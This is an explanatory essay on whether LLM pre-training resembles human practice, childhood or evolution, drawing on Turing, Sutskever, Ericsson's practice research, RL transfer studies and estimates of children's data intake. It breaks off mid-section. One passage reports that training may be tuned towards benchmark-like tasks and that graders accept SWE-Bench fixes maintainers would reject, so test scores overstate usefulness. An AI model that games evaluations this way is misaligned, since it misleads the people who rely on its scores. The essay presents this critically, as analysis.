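# Pre-training and human learning: is it like practice, childhood or evolution?

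## What pre-training is, and what it has been compared to

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of making a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. A neural network processes trillions of words of text and learns to predict what comes next at every point. Most of the model's knowledge of grammar, history or programming comes from this stage. Researchers disagree about what the process resembles in human life. Some compare it to thousands of hours of practice, some to the years when a child learns about the world, and some to evolution. Others place it between evolution and individual learning, and still others think it has no human counterpart.

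The disagreement matters because each comparison implies a different standard for judging models. If pre-training is like childhood, a model's need for so much text looks like a defect, since children need far less. If it is like evolution, that need is excusable, and a fair comparison between models and people starts only after pre-training.

### One prediction and one correction

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model's output for a given input depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers. Most current models have billions of them, and engineers usually initially set them at random.

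Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove." The network receives "She put the kettle on the" and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. With 50,000 tokens and random weights, each token, including "stove", gets a probability of roughly 1 in 50,000. The training program then computes the error as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 in 50,000 gives an error of about 15.6 bits, while 1 in 4 would give 2 bits.

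The network gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities, so the error shrinks if the score of "stove" goes up and the other scores go down. The upward push on the right token is proportional to 1 − p, and the downward push on each wrong token is proportional to the probability the network gave it. The correction is therefore large when the network was confidently wrong and almost zero when it was confidently right. Working backwards through the network, the program uses calculus to find whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight very slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This makes "stove" slightly more likely after "kettle on the". It probably also makes a few unintended predictions more likely, since the network uses the same weights for every other sentence. The program then moves on to more text.

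Other writers put the kettle on the hob or the table, so over many such sentences the probabilities of "stove", "hob" and "table" move towards the proportions in which people write them. The model learns from sentences about the capital of Australia in the same way, which is how its weights come to encode facts.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked pre-training in five small models, each with 124 million parameters. They saved snapshots during training and had them continue texts such as "This is". Before training, the continuations were random words, such as "gush liqueur Defense trophies Jakarta". After 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens, 99.8% of the output consisted of "the", commas and full stops. After 1,000 steps, the models kept repeating short phrases, and 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first". At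 10,000 steps, one model produced "a great way to make a difference in your life", and at a million steps it produced "a beautiful home in the desirable area of North Vancouver". The models' predictions first matched the frequencies of single tokens, then those of pairs, then those of longer and longer sequences.

By that point each model had processed 33 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents a family of six models in unusual detail, including their training data and logs. The largest has about 379 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. The team then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen text, with the same next-token objective. They call this stage "mid-training",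 but it is in effect the end of pre-training, since the objective does not change.

### What happens to the model afterwards

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For the largest K2 model, the team trained five separate copies this way, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, and a verifier graded the outcome. The team then merged the five copies into one model and finally trained it on demonstrations of behaviour it still lacked.

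A finished model can also adapt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described an early case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). Given a list of houses with their floor areas and prices, the model continues the pattern for the next house, doing a rough linear regression on numbers it was not trained on. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared the contents of the input to working memory in his own interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He called what is in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents.

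### Turing's child machine

People described machine learning as an upbringing before any machine could do it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that a computer would need no more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in written conversation. The weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes, about 6,000 times as much. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the program by hand in fifty years if they never had to discard any work, so he wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

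He proposed to program a child's mind and send it to school. He reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be slight enough to program easily.

A few lines later, Turing compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would have to build a machine, try to teach it, and then build another. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a mutation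 that would fix it.

Turing used education to describe what happens to one machine, and evolution to describe what happens across a series of machines as their designers improve them. By that distinction, pre-training counts as education. The evolutionary part would be the engineers' experiments, such as the small trial runs the K2 Team used to choose its learning rates and data mix before the expensive run. Calling pre-training itself evolution departs from Turing's distinction.

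Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. This has proved badly wrong. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) estimates that a modern model's language input is six orders of magnitude larger than a child's. Much of the case for comparing pre-training to evolution comes from trying to explain that gap.

### The exchange between Patel and Sutskever

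The question came up in its current form in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a conversation between Ilya Sutskever and Patel. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. After he compared today's models to a student who drills for programming contests, Patel wondered whether pre-training might give models that kind of practice without extra effort.

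Sutskever replied that pre-training uses an enormous amount of data, and that nobody has to think hard about which data to include, because the text already contains so much of what people do and think. He described it as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". But he said it is very hard to tell how a model relies on that text, or whether it makes a given mistake because the text happened to offer too little support. He concluded, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training."

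Patel then offered Sutskever two analogies for pre-training. One was the first 13, 15 or 18 years of life, when a person produces little of economic value but is coming to understand the world. The other was evolution, a search of some 3 billion years that produces a human ready to start a lifetime. Sutskever saw some similarity to both and said that pre-training "tries to play the role of both of these", but he also saw big differences.

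Sutskever's objection to the childhood comparison was that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows much less, yet knows it "much more deeply somehow" and would not make the mistakes that models make. He was more open to the comparison with evolution ("maybe"), though he suspected that evolution has an edge over pre-training. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without emotions. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but he needed hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this to suggest that evolution has built into people something like a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going that is available long before the final result. He thought it possible, but "not 100% obvious", that a model could learn the same thing from text.

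This is thin evidence, consisting of a clinical case told from memory and an impression about depth of knowledge that neither man measured. The remarks that pre-training has no human analogue and that it plays two human roles are consistent if an analogue has to work the same way as well as do the same job. Pre-training takes a network from nothing to general competence. In people, evolution does part of that job and growing up does the rest, but pre-training may work differently from both. Karpathy, who calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", and Amodei, who places it between evolution and human learning, both start from this overlap in roles.

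### Five questions for any comparison

A loose likeness is easy to find for a process this large, so the comparisons need breaking up. Five questions do most of the work:

1. What does the learner start with?
2. What data does it get, and how much?
3. What signal corrects it?
4. What is stored at the end?
5. What can it then learn quickly?

A comparison can do well on one of these and fail on another. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that finding similar stages in a model and a child is weaker evidence than changing the training data, its order or the architecture and finding that the model's development shifts as the theory predicts.

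A prior is what a learner brings to a task before seeing any data from it. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, the child's prior is a set of expectations about what human languages can be like, broad enough to allow all of them but narrow enough to make one learnable from modest evidence. A language model with random weights largely lacks this prior, but it doesn't start completely blank. Engineers have chosen its architecture, and Chang and colleagues fitted their vocabulary to 10 million lines of the training text before the first training step. Some models don't start from random weights. The developers of Solar Open 2 transplanted compatible parts of an earlier model's weights into the new one, then trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

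The usual measure of data use is sample efficiency, which Patel's later essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) defines as how much data a learner needs in a domain before it can operate there fluently and competently. This figure depends on when the counting starts. People look extraordinarily efficient if it starts at birth, and much of the evolution comparison is about whether to count their ancestors' experience as well. The kind of data differs too. Chang and colleagues shuffled their text, whereas a child's experience comes in an order and through several senses. The description of pre-training as reading what people wrote is also becoming outdated, since the K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pre-training text by machine.

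In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token. A network guessing evenly among 250,624 possible tokens gets about 18 bits of information from each one, and less as its guesses improve. Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that in reinforcement learning, a model may have to produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single bit telling it whether it was right or wrong. Turing had noticed the same limit. He wrote that if a pupil is taught only through rewards and punishments, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of them applied. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. He concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels. Next-token prediction is such a channel and carries much more information, but only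 about what comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true.

Pre-training produces a file of weights. The largest K2 model is 758 gigabytes and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.4 bits per token, so the weights cannot contain a full copy of the text. They hold some facts, some phrases, and procedures general enough to work on new input, such as the one that continues a list of house prices. Anyone comparing pre-training to something in human life has to specify which of these they mean, because a genome, a childhood and a course of practice leave different things behind.

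After pre-training, a model can learn in two ways. It can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, as with the houses, but its weights don't change, and it loses the pattern once that input is gone. Its developers can also train the weights further, which has a lasting effect but tends to require a great many examples. A person who learns a second programming language seems to learn it quickly and still retain it.

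## Pre-training as thousands of hours of practice

Sutskever brought up practice in his conversation with Patel before they discussed childhood and evolution, and he was talking about a stage of training that comes after pre-training. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. He gave the example of a coding model asked to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes the bug and introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model apologises again and brings back the old one.

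To explain this, Sutskever described two students of competitive programming, in which people write short programs to solve set problems quickly. One student practises for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career. Patel picked the 100-hour student, and Sutskever agreed. He thought models were like the 10,000-hour student, only more so, because developers gather every contest problem they can find, generate variations, and train the models on all of them.

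This was a criticism of reinforcement learning, where somebody has to choose what the model practises, unlike in pre-training. Sutskever suspected that people inadvertently choose tasks that resemble the tests they want the model to do well on at release. If the model also generalises poorly, it will be less useful than its test scores suggest.

Patel extended the comparison to pre-training. He asked what the 100-hour student had been doing before those 100 hours, and Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor. Patel then suggested that pre-training might be much like the 10,000 hours, except that the model gets them "for free" because the practice is already somewhere in the text. Sutskever didn't adopt the idea.

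The story doesn't show that long practice makes people narrow. The 100-hour student learns about a hundred times faster, so we would expect them to have a better career anyway. If the same student spent another 9,900 hours on contest problems, the lost time might hurt their career, but there is no obvious reason they would lose their talent. We still need to check whether the skill people gain from heavy practice is limited to tasks like the ones they practised, and whether pre-training is that kind of practice.

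### What practice does for people

The figure of 10,000 hours goes back to a study of violinists in West Berlin. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked professors at a music academy to name students who might become international soloists. They compared ten of these with ten good students from the same department and ten from the music education department, most of whom would probably become teachers. Each violinist estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone for each year since taking up the violin. By these estimates, the best group had practised for an average of 7,410 hours by age 18, the good group 5,301 and the music education group 3,420. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among elite performers.

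By age 20, the best group's average had passed 10,000 hours. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* turned this into the "10,000-hour rule", which treats 10,000 hours as the magic number for expertise. Ericsson himself rejected the rule. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) wrote that the research had found no such number, and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

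Other psychologists doubted that hours of practice explain as much as Ericsson claimed. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants and found an average correlation of 0.35 between accumulated practice and performance. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in performance between people that is associated with differences in their hours of practice, which was 12%. The team later corrected its figures, and *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) reports 14% overall, with 24% for games, 23% for music, 20% for sports, 5% for education and 1% for the professions. In the original analysis, practice also explained more of the variation in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in less predictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%).

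The violin study did not fully replicate. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated it with 39 violinists in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a violinist belonged to, and the violinists did not know the purpose of the study. The best group had averaged 8,224 hours of practice by age 18 and the good group 9,844, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only the less accomplished group, at 4,558 hours, had clearly practised less. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original.

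Ericsson and Harwell objected that the 2014 analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. By their strict definition, a qualified teacher works with one student and sets a goal the student can picture, feedback is immediate, and the student makes repeated attempts that get closer to the goal. An earlier reply, *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), had made much the same distinction. When Ericsson and Harwell removed the results that failed their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after correction for measurement error.

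That higher estimate depends heavily on which studies count. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had once rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some of his own that he had previously cited as support for deliberate practice. Counting only practice designed by a teacher doesn't do much to support the higher estimate either. In the Cleveland study, such practice explained 23% of the variance, slightly less than practice alone. The evidence suggests that practice has a substantial effect but leaves most of the difference between people unexplained.

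None of these percentages measures how much practice improves one person. If everybody practised for the same number of hours, hours would explain none of the differences between them, even if they had all improved a lot. Hambrick and colleagues describe a college student who went from recalling 7 random digits to recalling 79 after more than 200 hours of training. A comparison with a language model concerns this kind of change within a single learner, so the long argument over variance has little bearing on it.

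People differ widely in how much practice they need. In a sample of players from a Buenos Aires chess club, the reported hours needed to become a master ranged from 3,016 to 23,608, nearly a factor of eight. This makes a quick learner like Sutskever's 100-hour student believable, although the hundredfold gap in his story is far wider.

The evidence on whether expertise carries over to other tasks is closer to what he had in mind. According to the research that Ericsson and colleagues reviewed, experts react faster than other people in their own field but not on general tests of speed. They also remember typical material from their field far better than others do, but the advantage disappears when researchers rearrange it at random. A chess master, for instance, can reproduce a position from a real game after a brief look but does no better than anyone else with pieces scattered over the board.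 This fits the example of the 10,000-hour student quite well. But contest programming is much closer to ordinary software work than the experts' practice was to general speed tests or scattered chess pieces. These studies also compare experts with other people, so they don't show whether taking up chess or the violin changes how someone does on tests in other subjects.

### How much practice the text contains

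A person who reads 250 words a minute for 10,000 hours gets through 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the one the K2 Team used, is 75,000 times as large. One person reading nonstop would need around 86,000 years to finish it. Coincidentally, Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person also hears and sees 200 million tokens of language before adulthood.

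By the same arithmetic, any subject that takes up one 75,000th of the corpus, or about 0.0013%, gets a full 10,000 hours of reading. In terms of quantity, Patel's idea of free practice is correct for a huge number of subjects at once. This makes pre-training an odd match for the 10,000-hour student, whose supposed problem was doing only one thing.

But reading about a skill is different from practising it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the pre-training text contains descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps somebody took to do the job. He compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He says Claude can write convincingly about the game Dominion, which has plenty of strategy advice online, but its training is poorly suited to making it win. Reed treats programming as the exception, because the text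 of a program is the work itself. Pre-training might therefore include real practice at competitive programming, the case that started this discussion, though a published solution usually leaves out the failed attempts that came before it.

Pre-training also meets few of Ericsson's criteria for deliberate practice. It does provide immediate feedback on every token. But no teacher chooses the next passage based on the model's mistakes, and the program usually moves on to other text instead of letting the model retry a passage until it succeeds. The model also doesn't carry out a task from beginning to end. When it predicts the tenth word of a sentence, the previous nine are the human author's, even if the model would have chosen different ones. A bad guess therefore doesn't affect the rest of the sentence, whereas a violinist who loses the beat has to recover.

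### Memorised facts and learned procedures

If pre-training works like drill, a model should do best on what it has seen most often, and there is good evidence that it does. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier papers on the brittleness of models' reasoning, including ones by Razeghi and colleagues and by McCoy and colleagues. These papers all found that a model's reasoning depends on how often similar problems appear in its training data. This is unsurprising, since pre-training works by making many small corrections to the weights.

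A model that has seen many similar problems might have memorised answers or picked up a method, and frequency alone doesn't show which. To find out, Ruis and colleagues looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. They asked each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. A typical factual question was about the height of the world's tallest mountain. The mathematical ones involved short sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, or a linear equation.

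The direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect with an influence function:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here x is the document, θ stands for the model's weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the model's prediction error on the document. −∇L is the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts that movement for the curvature of the error over the training data near the current weights, and ∇f converts the adjusted movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. H is too large to compute exactly for models of this size, so the team approximated it. As a check, they removed high-scoring documents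 from the data for a smaller training run, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

They then ranked 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training text, by their influence on the response to each question. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions often demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or code for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while each factual answer relied on a mostly separate set of documents.

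This is hard to reconcile with the view that pre-training is rote repetition. The models seem to store facts much as a person memorises capitals, but they learn arithmetic more as a student learns from worked examples. This generalisation is still fairly modest. The team chose mathematics questions that the models already answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and the shared influence they report is between questions of the same type. A well-drilled contestant can also solve a new problem of a familiar type. Experts in the human studies can do this too, but they have no advantage outside their field.

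Other experiments found broader transfer. They used procedural data, meaning sequences that are generated by an explicit algorithm and contain no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training models briefly on such data before normal pre-training helped them learn better from language, code and mathematics. The paper compares this to infants stacking blocks before they move on to more sophisticated reasoning. The effect is partly selective, since *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of procedural data strengthen particular abilities. Still, one would not expect drill on data that contains no language to improve language learning.

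### Practice after pre-training

Reinforcement learning looks much more like practice, because the model makes complete attempts and receives a score. In a widely used method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task many times. The training program compares each attempt's score with the others, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

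The model needs so many attempts partly because it learns nothing when all of them fail. Suppose it solves a problem once in 500 tries. The chance of at least one success is about 1.6% in a group of 8 attempts and about 86% in a group of 1,000. A student in the same position can ask someone for an explanation. Developers give models similar help by having human experts write demonstrations, so that the model starts with some chance of success.

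This takes a surprising amount of human work. Patel describes job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings and consultants who prepare model market research. He estimates that every skill needs at least hundreds of experts to produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Reed cites an account from Mechanize, which builds training environments, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. Ericsson's violin teacher likewise finds a weakness and designs an exercise for it, but the teacher spends only an hour a week with one student, who does the rest of the work.

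Sutskever suspected that such training stays narrow, and older examples support him. Oxford Martin AIGI notes that when DeepMind trained a system on one Atari game, this usually interfered with learning another, and that its superhuman Go player could not have beaten a child at noughts and crosses. But those systems had no pre-training on text, so they are a poor guide to how such training affects language models. The essay credits next-token prediction with a breadth that game-playing systems never had, and hypothesises that models will improve less in untested areas as developers shift towards reinforcement learning.

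Direct tests on language models have given mixed results. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared many published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one field at a time. In both cases, the models improved greatly on tasks similar to the training tasks. On other tasks the gains were inconsistent, and they could vanish in fields that require a different pattern of reasoning.

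Other groups report more encouraging results. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) summarises work by Huan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on mathematics improved models across a wide range of general subjects. Supervised training on mathematics, in which the model imitates finished solutions, transferred much less. This fits poorly with the two-students story, because repeated attempts generalised better than imitation. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra and 13.1% on a set of cognitive puzzles, but did poorly on the games themselves. The paper suggests that the model learned a transferable skill at satisfying several constraints at once. The model may simply have got better at presenting its answers, since part of the reward was for the correct format.

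The field of practice matters as well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined transfer between four fields by calculating a floor that the model's accuracy on new problems should exceed with high confidence. The floor rose above the original model's in nine of the twelve combinations of training field and test field. Training on mathematics raised the floor in all the other fields, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning. SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated field, and training on any other field left its floor below 13%. A higher floor doesn't guarantee that actual accuracy rose by the same amount, but the uneven pattern fits the other studies.

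*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that practice is the right word. It varied a model's training prompts independently of how its answers were rewarded. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the replies, improved performance on mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics. Since people don't get better at algebra by practising conversation, the most likely explanation is that the model already had the ability from pre-training and reinforcement learning made it use that ability more reliably. The experiments involved single replies without extended reasoning, so a model that spends hours on a software project could behave differently.

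The evidence is weakest for longer projects. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that most open research on reinforcement learning for agents (models that act over many steps, using tools) trains them in a single field and reports gains in that field. Reed thinks that if this training generalised well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now, and he is unconvinced by Amodei's reply that the training will broaden as pre-training did. Reed's argument is somewhat persuasive, although companies don't publish everything they know about their training.

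The most relevant figure from 2026 on Sutskever's complaint about coding models comes second-hand, from Reed's essay. On SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. This supports the wider complaint that test scores overstate usefulness, but it is little evidence that models swap one bug for another, which remains an anecdote about the systems of 2025. Maintainers can also reject a working fix because it is clumsy or doesn't suit the rest of the code. And the gap might come from graders that check too little, in which case the training need not be at fault. To test the two-students story properly, someone would have to train copies of one model on increasing numbers of contest problems and see whether maintainers accepted more or less of their code.

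## How much a child hears, reads and sees

When Patel compared pre-training to growing up, Sutskever objected that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model. This is clearly true of words, but it is less clear once we count everything that reaches a child's senses. By one well-known calculation, a four-year-old has already taken in more data than a large language model.

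### Counting words

The usual estimates of how many words young children hear come from recorders the children wore. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child gets, puts the number at 2 to 7 million a year, citing Gilkerson and colleagues (2017). Gilkerson and colleagues studied 329 English-speaking families around Denver with children aged up to four. About once a month, parents put a recorder in the child's pocket and left it running all day, and software estimated how many words adults had spoken nearby. The average was about 12,300 words in a 12-hour day, which is roughly 1,000 an hour or 4.5 million a year.

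The difference between the most talkative 2% of families and the least talkative 2% adds up to about 30 million words over four years. Which words should count is also debatable. The software ignored television and other children but included adults talking among themselves. In *Talking to Children Matters* (2013), Weisleder and Fernald recorded 29 Spanish-learning toddlers and found that a child's vocabulary correlated with the amount of speech addressed to the child, but not with the amount overheard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant*, make a similar point about television, since a parent's words often come with a gesture or an object that parent and child are both looking at.

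Researchers usually train child-sized language models on no more than 100 million words. The BabyLM organisers multiplied the yearly range of 2 to 7 million words by 12, which gives 24 to 84 million by the start of adolescence, and set their limit a little above that. *ChapGTP, ILLC's Attempt at Raising a BabyLM* (2023) describes the same limit as a child's input up to the age of 13. The limit is a generous upper estimate extrapolated from children under five. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses an even higher upper estimate for American children, about a million words a month.

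In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens by adulthood. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, about twice the rate in the Denver recordings. The total equals 150 million words, which takes 75,000 hours at his rate, or about 11 hours a day for 18 years. His rate isn't necessarily too high, because he includes words that people read. Someone who reads for an hour a day between the ages of 8 and 18, at 250 words a minute, adds about 55 million words to the 81 million they would hear by adulthood at the Denver rate.

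The K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens is near the low end for large recent models. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Patel estimates that the leading models were trained on tens to hundreds of trillions, but their developers mostly keep these figures secret. The table shows how many times larger the two known training sets are than a person's language input by age 18, assuming each yearly rate stays constant throughout childhood.

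| Assumed rate | Tokens by age 18 | 15 trillion tokens is larger by | 40 trillion tokens is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million words a year (low end of the BabyLM range) | 48 million | 310,000 times | 830,000 times |
| 4.5 million words a year (Denver average) | 108 million | 140,000 times | 370,000 times |
| 7 million words a year (high end of the BabyLM range) | 168 million | 89,000 times | 240,000 times |
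| 2,000 words an hour (Patel) | 200 million | 75,000 times | 200,000 times |
| 12 million words a year (a million a month) | 288 million | 52,000 times | 140,000 times |

Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". By his estimate of human input, a gap that large requires a corpus of nearly 200 trillion tokens. This is within the range he gives for leading models but well above the sizes in the table, for which the gap is closer to a hundred thousand or a few hundred thousand fold. His phrase fits a four-year-old better. At the Denver rate, a child has heard about 24 million tokens by age four, and 15 trillion is 620,000 times as many. Since a four-year-old already speaks in full sentences, this may be the fairer comparison for how much data it takes to learn grammar.

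Corpus size can also understate how much text a model processes, because developers sometimes train on the same text more than once. The recent BabyLM competitions let a model go through its corpus ten times, so a model with a 100-million-word corpus can process a billion words. The early rounds had no limit, and their organisers argued that people can also return to what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for this assumption, and that an infant is exposed to the data only once.

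### LeCun's four-year-old

Children also learn from what they see and touch, and Yann LeCun thinks that leaving this out gets the comparison backwards. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the calculation in 2024. It goes like this:

1. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. At 10 bytes a second each, they carry 20 megabytes a second.
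2. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 petabytes, which is 1,150 terabytes.
4. A large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes each, that is 20 terabytes.

The child has therefore taken in about 58 times as much data, counting only vision. Yann LeCun gives a rounded version of the same calculation in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*.

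The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a later version of this comparison with a larger figure for text. In it, LeCun puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. That change alone reduces the child's lead from 58 times as much data to about 12 times.

The figure of 10 bytes per fibre is a bigger problem. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) measured how much information optic nerve fibres carry in guinea pigs. They showed isolated retinas short films of natural scenes, with motion like that caused by a moving eye or object. They played each film 60 to 100 times and recorded the electrical spikes of ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. A cell's spikes varied over the course of a film and also between showings of the same film. The variation between showings is noise,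 so the researchers subtracted it from the total variation to get the information the cell was sending about the scene.

Cells averaged between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on their type. Weighting each type by how common it is, Koch and colleagues estimated that a guinea pig's 100,000 or so fibres carry 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about ten times as many fibres, and Live Science reports that the researchers put its rate at roughly 10 million bits a second, or about 10 per fibre. LeCun's figure of 10 bytes, or 80 bits, is eight times as much.

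Even a perfectly reliable cell couldn't reach LeCun's figure of 80 bits a second at the firing rates in the experiment. Koch and colleagues calculated that it could send only about 20 to 40, depending on its type. Human cells may differ, and results also vary with what the animal is shown. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* lists measurements from about 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashing spots, to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells, all far below LeCun's figure.

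At 10 bits a second per fibre, both eyes send 144 terabytes in the first four years. This total counts much of the information twice, because the two eyes see mostly the same things. If the second eye adds only a fifth to what the first one sends, the total is 86 terabytes.

Text can also be measured by the space it takes up or by the information it carries. LeCun's 20 terabytes is the space needed to store the text at two bytes per token, which is enough to label any token in a vocabulary of 65,536. But text is predictable, and someone who has read "She put the kettle on the" learns very little from the next word. English is commonly estimated to carry about 1 bit of information per character, or roughly 4 bits per token instead of 16. Koch and colleagues measured information, so the 4-bit figure is better to compare with theirs. The next table gives the child's visual input as a multiple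 of the model's text.

| Child's visual input by age four | 10 trillion tokens, as stored | 40 trillion tokens, as stored | 40 trillion tokens, as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 terabytes (LeCun) | 58 | 14 | not comparable |
| 144 terabytes (10 bits a second per fibre) | 7 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 86 terabytes (the same, allowing for overlap between the eyes) | 4 | 1.1 | 4 |

At the measured rate, the child is still slightly ahead, but by far less than a factor of 58. Counting up to age 18 would raise the multiples about sixfold, since a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours by then. But many models now train on images as well as text, and none of these figures include those images.

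The result also depends on where in the visual system one measures. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, says that about a million bits a second leave the retina and only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives them. At the lower rate, a four-year-old has received 72 gigabytes, and 40 trillion tokens of text contain nearly 300 times as much information. The review's rates are rough and come from other work, and its rate for the retina is a twentieth of the one derived from Koch and colleagues for both eyes. They are still a good reason not to treat the eye's output as what the brain learns from.

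### Seeing the same kitchen again

The most common objection to LeCun's argument is that sensory input is extremely repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, calls the raw bitrate "meaningless" for this reason. In its example, someone sits in a room staring at a computer screen, and almost all the data their eyes send is predictable from what came before. The essay adds that attempts to measure the information in images, video and sound usually find the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that small models learn these kinds of data easily.

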